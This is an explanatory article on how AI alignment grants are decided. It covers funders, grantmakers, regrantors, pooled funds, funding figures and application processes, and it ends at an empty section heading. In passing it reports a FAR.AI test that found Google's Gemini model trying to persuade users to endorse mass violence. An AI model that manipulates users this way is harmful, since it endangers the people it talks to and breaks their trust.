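# How AI alignment grants are decided: grantmakers, regrantors and coordination between funders

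## Who funds AI alignment work and who makes the decisions

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. AI companies do part of this work themselves. Researchers and small organisations outside those companies depend largely on grants, and most of the grant money comes from a few very rich people. These donors seldom choose individual projects themselves. Some employ staff to choose for them, some give to funds that others run, and some give a budget to an individual whose judgement they trust. Published funding totals mostly cover "AI safety", which also includes policy, security and the training of new researchers, and few funders report alignment separately.

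### From donor to researcher

Up to four parties handle a grant. The funder is the person or organization that provides the money. A grantmaker decides or recommends where it goes. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without charitable status. The researcher is the final recipient.

Suppose a researcher who has just finished a doctorate wants $50,000 to spend eight months testing whether the reasoning a language model writes out matches how it reaches its answers. She has no employer and no charity backing her. She applies through Lightcone Commons, a platform that the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong launched in July 2026 to connect donors with projects. The platform's *Apply for funding* requires four sections, covering what she is working on, what she would do with the money, who is involved, and the logistics.

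In this invented case, the money comes from a retired software executive who knows little about alignment. Some years ago he put $2 million into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which he can recommend grants whenever he likes. He took the tax deduction when he paid in, so he is under no pressure to give the money out quickly. He decides how much to give this year and whose judgement to follow.

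*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, warns would-be grantmakers that funders may override their decisions or rule out some of their favourite projects. Its example is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures stopped funding some of the areas that its advisers at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, had been working in. Coefficient Giving tells other donors that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue.

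The executive follows the recommendations of one of the platform's evaluators, who are specialists that rank projects for funders. The evaluator reads the application and judges both the plan and the applicant. This involves less calculation in AI safety than in some other areas of philanthropy. 80,000 Hours describes a mixture of rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Grantmakers also call people who have worked with the applicant, since applicants may overstate their own record. The evaluator also decides what size and terms to recommend. She could suggest $25,000 for a pilot, or a grant whose second half is paid only if the first months go well. Here she recommends the full $50,000. The executive pays $52,500, because the platform adds 3 per cent for itself and 2 per cent for the evaluator.

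Some grants start with the grantmaker rather than an applicant. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders from the public grants platform Manifund. Grantmakers there and elsewhere look for founders, suggest projects and then fund those projects.

Most donor-advised funds pay only registered charities, so the executive's fund cannot send $50,000 directly to the researcher. It pays Lightcone's nonprofit instead. Staff there decide whether her research counts as charitable. If it does, they act as her fiscal sponsor, do the final checks and pass on the money, though they can also refuse. If she were founding a company, she might not be able to use the executive's charitable money. She would then need a funder who could pay from a personal account or through an ordinary company.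 *Lightcone Commons*, the platform's launch post, mentions a limited liability company that signs contracts for this kind of funding. An applicant in Russia or India would probably get nothing, because Lightcone has found it nearly impossible to send money there.

This legal step can influence which grants a grantmaker considers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants from 2017 until August 2026, was part of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *Closing the LTFF*, one of its outgoing managers explains that many of the most exciting grants went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy, which took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the charity to legal and reputational risk. Over time, the manager began to rule out grants that the charity would have struggled to carry out.

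Once the researcher has the money, she decides how to do the work, within any conditions attached to the grant. Her grantmaker may speak to her every other week or once a year.

### Pooled, delegated and independent decisions

The researcher could have sent the same request elsewhere, and a different set of people would have decided it.

In a pooled arrangement, many donors combine their money and one procedure decides where it goes. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, works this way, and donors accept its choices however much they gave. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000 per grant and lists individuals as eligible. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which is also an appeal for donations, the fund argues that donors acting alone tend to find the most visible projects, which least need more money.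 It concedes that a well-connected donor who knows the field may do better than the fund.

In a delegated arrangement, one donor has several people decide on grants. Until 2026 the clearest example was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organised grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel of recommenders advised on where his money should go. About 40 other people hold budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quicker grants.

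In an independent arrangement, each decision-maker acts alone. For example, a donor can write a cheque to the researcher. A regrantor, an individual with wide freedom to spend a budget of other people's money, can also decide alone. A regrantor on Manifund who liked the researcher's proposal could approve all $50,000 without asking a colleague.

Real arrangements mix these. A regrantor decides independently how to grant money that someone else has delegated. On Lightcone Commons, several funders share one procedure for splitting costs, but each controls its own budget and chooses which evaluators to follow.

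### Who gives how much

The table below uses the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin. "Plan" marks a funder's target or forecast, and "Est." marks an estimate by Manifund or a figure based on private communication. The other amounts come from grant records or were reported by funders and their staff. The staff numbers are best guesses at full-time equivalents working on AI safety.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Staff |
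|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaking organisation, mainly for Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B (plan) | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M (est.) | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M (plan, since withdrawn from its website) | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M (plan) | 11 |
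| Astralis Foundation | UK and Swedish foundation pooling over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M (plan) | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform shared by several funders | $0 | $45M (plan) | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M (est.) | $40M (est.) | 1 |
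| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M (est.) | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | about $0 | $11M (est.) | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin fund backed by the investor Jan Beckers | no figure | $10M (est.) | 2 |
| Manifund | Open platform for donors and regrantors | $6M | $8M (est.) | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Pooled fund (2025 figure is the Long-Term Future Fund's) | $1.2M | $4M (est.) | 1 |

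Some of these figures are uncertain. Coefficient Giving's $409 million is the sum of two public lists of grants, which are incomplete. They omit a $160 million grant to the research organisation Resolution, announced in July 2026. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 as an allocation to catastrophic risks in general, while 80,000 Hours treats it as spending on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals include other causes; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share at about $29 million of $34.33 million. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's total at roughly $350 million by doubling a half-year figure, but by November the estimate had dropped to $200 million. Manifund's separate grants database, Trace, lists $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, compared with $40 million here.

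Money that one funder passes to another can also appear twice. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, so part of what BlueDot gives away may already be in the top row. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of grants through Manifund between January and 1 November 2026, when Manifund's own total was $7.05 million. About $2 million left over from the Long-Term Future Fund counts towards both its successor's row and Lightcone Commons. These overlaps badly distort the small rows but barely affect the overall total, since together they come to less than $20 million and the 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion.

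Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of the 2025 column and 54 per cent of the 2026 one. The drop depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, and Manifund notes that the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November. The rows also do not correspond neatly to sources of money. Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Lightcone's first list of funders had him giving about $5 million more. Some of Coefficient Giving's money, meanwhile, comes from other donors. Tuna and Moskovitz could keep giving at this rate for years. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at roughly $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds.

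The number of people who make grant decisions is also small. The staff column adds up to 140, but that includes operations and communications staff. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing the grantmaking itself.

The table leaves out governments. Its largest omission in alignment funding may be the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund that pools money from governments, companies and philanthropies. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the fund at £27 million and announced its first 60 projects (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

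Trace listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding across all years on 1 November 2026. *Announcing Trace* put the total at $2.8 billion when the site launched in August. Giving at the 2026 pace would add less than $500 million in that time, so some of the increase must come from older grants that Manifund added after the launch.

### How the funders arrived

Coefficient Giving began as Open Philanthropy, which grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It dates its first work on AI safety to 2015, when the field was tiny. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. The 2017 estimate can hardly include the $30 million that Tuna and Moskovitz gave to OpenAI's nonprofit that year, according to Forbes India, so early totals depend a good deal on what their compilers counted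 as safety. The Long-Term Future Fund also started in 2017, when few others were making grants in the area. By its closure it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or around $42,000 each. Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, supported the fund and shared staff with it until the two set out to become more separate, as *EA Funds organisational update* explains. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 as a vehicle for Tallinn's money.

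The FTX Future Fund, another large funder, opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November. It gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, and it closed when his exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its grantees lost funding they had been counting on. Open Philanthropy made rescue grants to some of them, but its staff was thin. According to *New roles on my team*, three people who had worked on its AI grants had left for other roles in 2021, and the grantmaker who took up the work in late 2022 spent the first months almost entirely on the rescue. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-written page and so a weak source, quotes an estimate of $46 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023. Manifund began its regranting programme that year and, according to *Regranting in 2026*, has repeated it every year since.

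Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It described the change as part of a plan to work for more donors, and turned its programme areas into funds that others could pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Across all causes, it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than double that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Most of the growth in 2026 still came from established funders, and all the big funders in Manifund's July list except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. But the AI company Anthropic has since gone public, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

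Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026 with Tallinn and Moskovitz among its first funders. A month later the Long-Term Future Fund closed with about $3.7 million unspent. Its managers set aside roughly $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund and kept control of the other $2.8 million, which they planned to give away mostly through Lightcone's first round.

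## Foundations and advisers whose staff choose the grants

More than half of the money expected for AI safety in 2026 passes through Coefficient Giving, where salaried staff choose the grants. They investigate proposals full-time and usually keep in touch with grantees afterwards. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation also rely on staff, but much less is public about how they decide.

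### How Coefficient Giving makes a grant

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages. A staff member, called the investigator, usually finds a person or organisation that might merit a grant and arranges a conversation. An investigator who wants to continue writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. This stage, called Strong Interest, lets senior staff raise doubts before anyone asks the applicant for detailed information. Staff often skip it when the applicant came through an open call, or when they renew a grant without making it much larger.

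The investigator then asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how they would use grants of different sizes. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, but complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

If the case still looks strong, the investigator expands the note and sends it to a manager and senior leaders, who generally decide within one to two weeks. Sometimes they want changes first, such as a narrower focus or money for an extra hire. Certain senior staff can skip this step for some grants because they have a small pool of "discretionary" money.

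Approval at this point is still conditional. The company that employs most of the staff generally does not pay grants itself but recommends them to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That entity or partner does the legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5 per cent of conditionally approved grants have received money, and in most other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024 the median wait between formal approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and for American nonprofits, and 76 days for universities outside the United States.

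After payment, the investigator commonly asks for an update every six months, by phone or through a form. Coefficient Giving does not require written reports by default, though the law sometimes does, for example when the money goes to an individual or a company. If a grant is eligible for renewal, staff investigate again as it nears its end, this time focusing on what the grantee has achieved.

Staff sped up this process in 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Staff have also shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, they approved $10 million to help him set up an institute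 encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The head of this work says the hurry is mainly because AI that could transform society may arrive within a few years, and a great deal of new philanthropic money may arrive too. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more to them than money in two years. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

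Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Manifund gives a higher figure for 2025, but with a somewhat different scope. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### Open calls and grants that staff seek out

Some projects reach an investigator through a request for proposals, in which the foundation describes the work it wants and lets anyone apply. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, first filled in a form meant to take no more than an hour. At that stage staff looked mainly at whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, and at the applicant's record and strategic judgement. They aimed to answer within three weeks and gave most applicants no feedback.

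Applicants who passed the first stage wrote a full proposal, which took another two to six hours, and waited up to three weeks for a second answer. After that, an investigator took the case and the ordinary process began. Strong applications could go to Good Ventures or to more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such projects.

Staff can also start with a problem that nobody has applied to solve. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team says that staff identify a gap, find someone who could found a project to fill it, and help that person start quickly. The team's list of gaps included a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes reshaping the staff's plan for a project around the founder's strengths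 and views.

This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications or renewals. Coefficient Giving closed the governance call partly to free staff for it, although it still expected to increase its spending on AI governance. The change helps it fund work that no applicant has proposed, but makes it harder for people the staff do not already know to be considered. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. It particularly hopes to attract people who now work at leading AI companies.

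### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, does theoretical and experimental research on alignment. Its founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads Resolution. In July 2026, a month after its launch, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported.

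Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the money into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. It will pay for:

- researchers and operations staff, on salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, though without matching the equity that leading AI companies offer;
- the use of AI models to do part of the theoretical work;
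- processors for small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs;
- a small regranting budget for outside alignment research and for infrastructure that Resolution shares with other groups.

At launch, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders argue that theory makes automated research more useful because even a partial proof helps researchers identify promising directions. If they cannot find a more reliable way to align AI, they hope at least to learn what makes alignment hard.

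The decision took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, whereas Coefficient Giving says complex grants usually take four to six months. Neither organisation's announcement names the people who approved the grant. Coefficient Giving describes it as a heavy bet from the start on a team in which it has great confidence. Holding back $52 million limits the loss if Resolution cannot recruit the people it wants, but Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now and carries the risk alone.

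The grant is almost as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed to this area in 2024, and more than five times the $30 million that Tuna and Moskovitz gave OpenAI in 2017. It is also more than Manifund expects any funder to give to AI safety in 2026, apart from Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview. According to Pirate Wires, the grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

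Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Stan put Redwood's grant at $36 million, which may refer to an earlier award or to roughly one year of this one. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four.

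### What the main donors can rule out

Good Ventures formally approves its advisers' recommendations almost automatically, but this does not mean that it will fund anything they like. If the staff know that it will refuse a whole area, they have little reason to investigate projects in that area, and projects they do not investigate are not counted in the approval rate.

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that together made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, including work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default. Staff at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had wanted to explore whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* lists two more affected areas that are closer to alignment: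 AI governance groups willing to work with the political right, and community building among rationalists, the movement centred on LessWrong.

Moskovitz explained that grants take his time and energy to defend, as well as his money, and that he was less willing to defend work that had not convinced him. He supported other donors funding that work instead.

The research group Rethink Priorities lost support for much of its animal work. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, another foundation agreed to support its insect projects through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. The writer suspected that research on digital sentience had also lost funding, but called this speculative.

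Good Ventures later relaxed some of these limits. By October 2025, more than a year after the original decision, it was open to work on digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case.

In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka, who runs Lightcone, criticises the donors' influence over what the staff can fund. Open Philanthropy sent the podcast a written response instead of a guest. According to the review of funders, Moskovitz need not pay for work he does not want to defend, but the staff should publish a list of projects they would have funded without his objections, so that other donors could fund them. Coefficient Giving does share such projects with the donors it advises, but a public list would reach many more people.

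Applicants can also suffer when a foundation closes one of its own programmes. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, the foundation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It kept evaluating the proposals it already had, but expected to support fewer of them than it had planned.

### Longview and advice to private donors

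Longview's staff look for projects, assess them and recommend them to rich clients, who each decide whether to pay. The staff make the final choice only in Longview's own funds. Coefficient Giving's staff also make recommendations, but they can expect Good Ventures to approve nearly all of those within the areas it has accepted. Longview publishes too little about its recommendations for outsiders to know how often its clients agree.

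The review of funders strongly criticizes Longview. Its writer, who kept a public list of AI safety funders for several years, found no way to apply to Longview and only a few published examples of its grants, which looked reasonable but not exceptional. The writer also worried that Longview's public material discussed malicious or reckless people using AI but did not mention AI itself taking control. The writer asked Longview to publish a database of the grants it has advised on and to explain how it finds and evaluates them.

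A Longview grantmaker replied to the review, agreeing that there was little good public evidence that the organisation's work was useful. The grantmaker offered to share much more with anyone seriously considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety, or closely advising such a person. The reviewer asked why the information could not be public, since only some of it was likely to be sensitive. People who introduce a rich acquaintance to Longview often do not know beforehand that they will have the chance, so they cannot ask for the evidence in time and may send someone to an adviser whose choices they have never seen.

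The reviewer's argument is stronger. Longview could publish its reasons for grants except where clients may want privacy or publicity could harm the project. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, publishes its reasons for grants from one of its own funds. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants, worth just over $1.1 million in total, with the amount and the reason for each. The largest, $500,000, went to the research organisation FAR.AI for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Founders Pledge cites an earlier FAR.AI test, after which Google made its Gemini model much less likely to try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. A donor can check that example and disagree with the conclusion. The comparison with Longview is inexact, because private clients' grants are harder to publish than those of a staff-run fund.

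### Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation

Macroscopic, formerly called Polaris Ventures, began in 2019. Its staff choose grants to prevent the misuse of AI, protect the welfare of AI systems and help advanced AI systems cooperate with one another. In July 2026 it had no general application form and no open request for proposals, so it was largely up to its staff to find projects to fund.

The OpenAI Foundation had no open application route then either. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs its work on what it calls AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. By July it had announced $130 million of grants, and it planned to give $1 billion across all its causes during 2026. An applicant can learn little from these broad themes about what an alignment project would need to show or who would decide whether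 to fund it.

### What full-time staff can do and what they miss

A full-time grantmaker can follow an organisation for years, which makes very large grants easier to justify. Coefficient Giving's staff have watched the results of their AI grants for over a decade, and grantees tell them things that are not public. The staff can also encourage an organisation that is doing well to ask for more money, which Coefficient Giving credits for some of the growth at Redwood and Epoch, and they have time to create new organisations.

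Large foundations lean towards bigger requests, even when they can decide quickly, because each grantmaker has so much money to distribute. The head of the governance team expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Spending $30 million in grants of $50,000 would take 600 grants. The preferred size for a first grant under the governance call was generally $200,000 to $2 million a year, though people with smaller projects could apply if other funders had turned them down.

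A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that so much staff time was necessary. The commenter had been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose temporary recommenders study the field for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million.

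The head of the governance team answered that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may want other funders to avoid relying on Coefficient Giving. Its extra plans may be useful, but not as good as other uses of the money. It may have found ways to spend more since its last grant, or be waiting for someone to investigate it. The last two reasons partly support the criticism, because they result from a shortage of staff time rather than doubts about the work. But a short review would not by itself produce the new organisations the team is looking for.

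The review of funders instead criticizes Coefficient Giving for relying too much on credentials and other visible signs of quality, and so missing unusual projects that could matter a great deal. It also objects to the money going to academics and to research on testing and interpreting current models. Its writer thinks much of this research cannot work for far more capable systems. The review suggests hiring people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits.

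The foundation's criteria partly support this criticism. In its governance call, the foundation preferred research leaders with a strong record who worked at or with an established institution, and it discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. It allowed exceptions for well-defined projects by less experienced people. The Resolution grant addresses part of the criticism by putting a great deal of money into alignment theory. It is weaker evidence that the foundation will back people without credentials, because Irving came to Resolution from one of the most senior research jobs in the field.

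Coefficient Giving has other programmes for individuals, including one for career changes, and the reviewer thought some of those grants had turned out well. It also has an open call for work that brings people into the field or supports them there. UC Santa Cruz's listing of that programme, *Open call*, describes awards ranging from small grants for individuals to multi-year support for organisations, with an average of around $300,000.

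## Pooled funds run by a committee or one manager

A donor to a pooled fund doesn't choose the grants and learns what they were only afterwards, if the managers publish them. In return, even a small donor gets grantmakers who see far more projects than one person could find alone. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* adds that managers who have read thousands of applications can warn grantees about what usually goes wrong. Once a fund has its legal checks and payment system in place, each extra grant also costs little to process, whereas a donor acting alone pays nearly all of that overhead every time.

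New donations to a pooled fund pay for grants that would otherwise have narrowly missed out, because the managers would have made the best grants anyway. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of such grants for donors in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* and asked anyone who knew of a better use for the money to give there instead.

### From application to payment at the Long-Term Future Fund

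Anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund without an introduction. In 2020 it had five managers and ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and approved 263 of them, for a total of about $9.1 million, or an average of $34,600 each.

One manager took charge of each application as its principal investigator. They weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost, sometimes after interviewing the applicant or calling a referee, and scored it from −5 to +5. One Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed that colleagues made explicit cost-effectiveness estimates for only 5 to 20 per cent of grants.

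Other managers could then read the application and add their own scores. If the average was above a threshold, the fund approved the grant. Suppose the researcher who wanted $50,000 for eight months' work had applied, and the investigator gave her a 4 while two colleagues gave her 2 and 2.5. Her average of 2.83 would have been enough in the spring of 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but not in August, when it was 2.9.

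The threshold rose because the fund was short of money. Its managers ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list they could fund with different sums. The grants below are fictional, but the managers adapted them from real applications.

| Money for six months | Threshold | A grant the fund could add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study new ways in which AI models fail |
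| $1M | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of studying how models work inside |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change direction after an earlier grant produced little |
| $10M | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers do not think matters much |

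That August the fund had about $1 million in reserves and pledges, against a target of $5 million. It did not try to save money from good years for bad ones. The managers argued that they had no special knowledge of when to spend, that individuals and large foundations could invest unspent money better, and that donors had complained about funds leaving donations unspent. As a result, when donations fell, the fund soon applied a stricter standard to applicants. The scores were rough, since managers scored carefully mainly when a grant was close to the threshold.

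After the managers voted for a grant, staff at the host charity checked whether the charity could lawfully make it. In late 2021 the managers referred two grants, totalling $110,000, to private donors instead. One was for general alignment research, which might have gone beyond what a charity could fund. The other was for independent study, whose public benefit is sometimes hard to prove.

The fund also published the reasons for its grants. The report *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covered 34 grants worth about $2.1 million and listed most of them under the manager who evaluated them. Evan Hubinger wrote that the fund gave $305,000 to a summer fellowship in alignment for people from other fields mainly because its mentors were strong, though he worried that the fellows might not stay. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, approved $250,000 for one student's biology degree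 but feared that paying for degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the cause. Grantees read these accounts before publication and could ask the fund to leave them out, as two did.

Many of the same people launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund in December 2023 for donors who wanted to support only AI work. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scoring system, with a threshold likely to fall between 2.5 and 3. Its managers try to screen out work that could speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. They also did more to seek out grants themselves, for example to bring information security specialists into AI safety. Donors could learn less about the results, at least at first, because the fund promised detailed announcements but meanwhile used its *Grants* page to list grants the team had recommended at the older fund. Lightcone's nonprofit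 now hosts the fund.

### Why the fund closed and why applicants waited

When the Long-Term Future Fund's managers stepped back in August 2026, they closed it instead of giving its name to a new team. In *Closing the LTFF*, the lead manager argues that the fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, and that new managers should earn their own reputation.

The old fund deliberately relied on part-time managers who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. The lead manager thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work to form deep views, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook. But the part-time managers' other jobs competed for their attention, and by 2026 several of them thought those jobs mattered more. The Transformative AI Fund is instead run full-time by Lowe Lundin, who used to lead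 AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and is hiring an associate. Lundin's team expects grants above $300,000 to be rare.

The old fund's giving had already shrunk from $9.1 million in the year ending March 2023 to about $1.2 million in 2025. It no longer takes applications or donations, and its former managers are only distributing the $2.8 million they kept.

Applicants had complained about slow answers for years. While the fund was looking for a new chair, one manager estimated the typical delay at about a month and the average at about two, called this very bad, and said the shortage of money probably made it worse. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the managers' taste but criticises their poor responsiveness and lack of structure. Its writer suspected that the later problem was just a lack of money, and noted that many good applicants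 were working on applications to a fund with little to give.

The closure added another delay. The managers copied applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants had agreed to share them, and promised an answer to everyone still waiting. The new fund aims to reply faster, but it has not set a target and has warned that its first few months will be slow.

A full-time team should reduce the delays caused by part-time managers, but it won't help applicants whose projects are good enough to fund when the fund has run out of money.

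### One manager spending several donors' money

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund avoids committee delays by leaving grant decisions to JueYan Zhang, a former investment manager who started the fund in September 2023 and runs it alone. Its donors have typically been people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. In early 2025 the fund had no application process, so Zhang approached people about funding or they approached Zhang.

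The fund has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to its own profile on Manifund, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Through Manifund, it has given $4.6 million to 46 projects since 2024, or about $100,000 each. Manifund's estimate of $40 million in grants for 2026 is hard to reconcile with the fundraising total unless the fund has recently received a lot of money, so the profile may be out of date.

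The review of funders praises Zhang's speed and recommends that more rich people give one capable person this much freedom. It finds the fund better at emergency bridge funding than at ongoing support. Bridge funding keeps a project going until other money arrives, for example when a researcher's next grant is three months late.

Donors also know whom to hold responsible for a bad grant, which is harder with a committee. But nobody else has to approve a grant, and the work stops if Zhang is ill or busy. Schmidt Sciences' profile *JueYan Zhang* also lists seats on two charity boards, advisory work and a role making early grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

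### Longview's tests for a public fund

Longview launched the Emerging Challenges Fund in August 2022 so that anyone could support its work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, and made six grants.

Longview's staff applied two tests to this fund on top of their usual ones. According to Longview Philanthropy, they asked:

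- whether the project had a public and convincing explanation of how it would make a difference, which a wide range of donors could accept;
- whether the project would benefit from having many funders, for example to show that it was independent of the AI industry or of one large donor.

Grantees had to pass the first test and often, but not always, passed the second. The second might matter for grants like the fund's largest of 2024, in which Longview Philanthropy gave $733,000 to six European civil society organisations as emergency support for work on the EU's AI Act. Groups that try to influence how governments regulate AI companies have good reason to avoid depending on people who own shares in those companies.

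The first test excluded projects that were confidential or hard to explain to strangers, however good they were. Longview supported such projects through its private funds, which are offered to people giving more than $100,000 and report only to donors. Small donors therefore funded the grants that were easiest to defend, while large donors could also support riskier ones.

Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund had 2,171 donors, but it was a single source of income for a grantee because one team at Longview decided whether to renew the grant. In 2026 Longview decided to close the fund. It explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million by then, and Longview planned a last round for late 2026.

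Its closure came at a bad time for small donors. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose charities, runs a Risks and Resilience Fund that had relied on two grantmakers since 2023: the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Its staff explain in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that they cannot apply their assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund to its successor, which has a different team and scope. They approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was ready for them to evaluate. Until they have assessed more funds in early 2027, they will hold at least part of what donors give from October 2026 onward.

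### The Alignment Project and its partners

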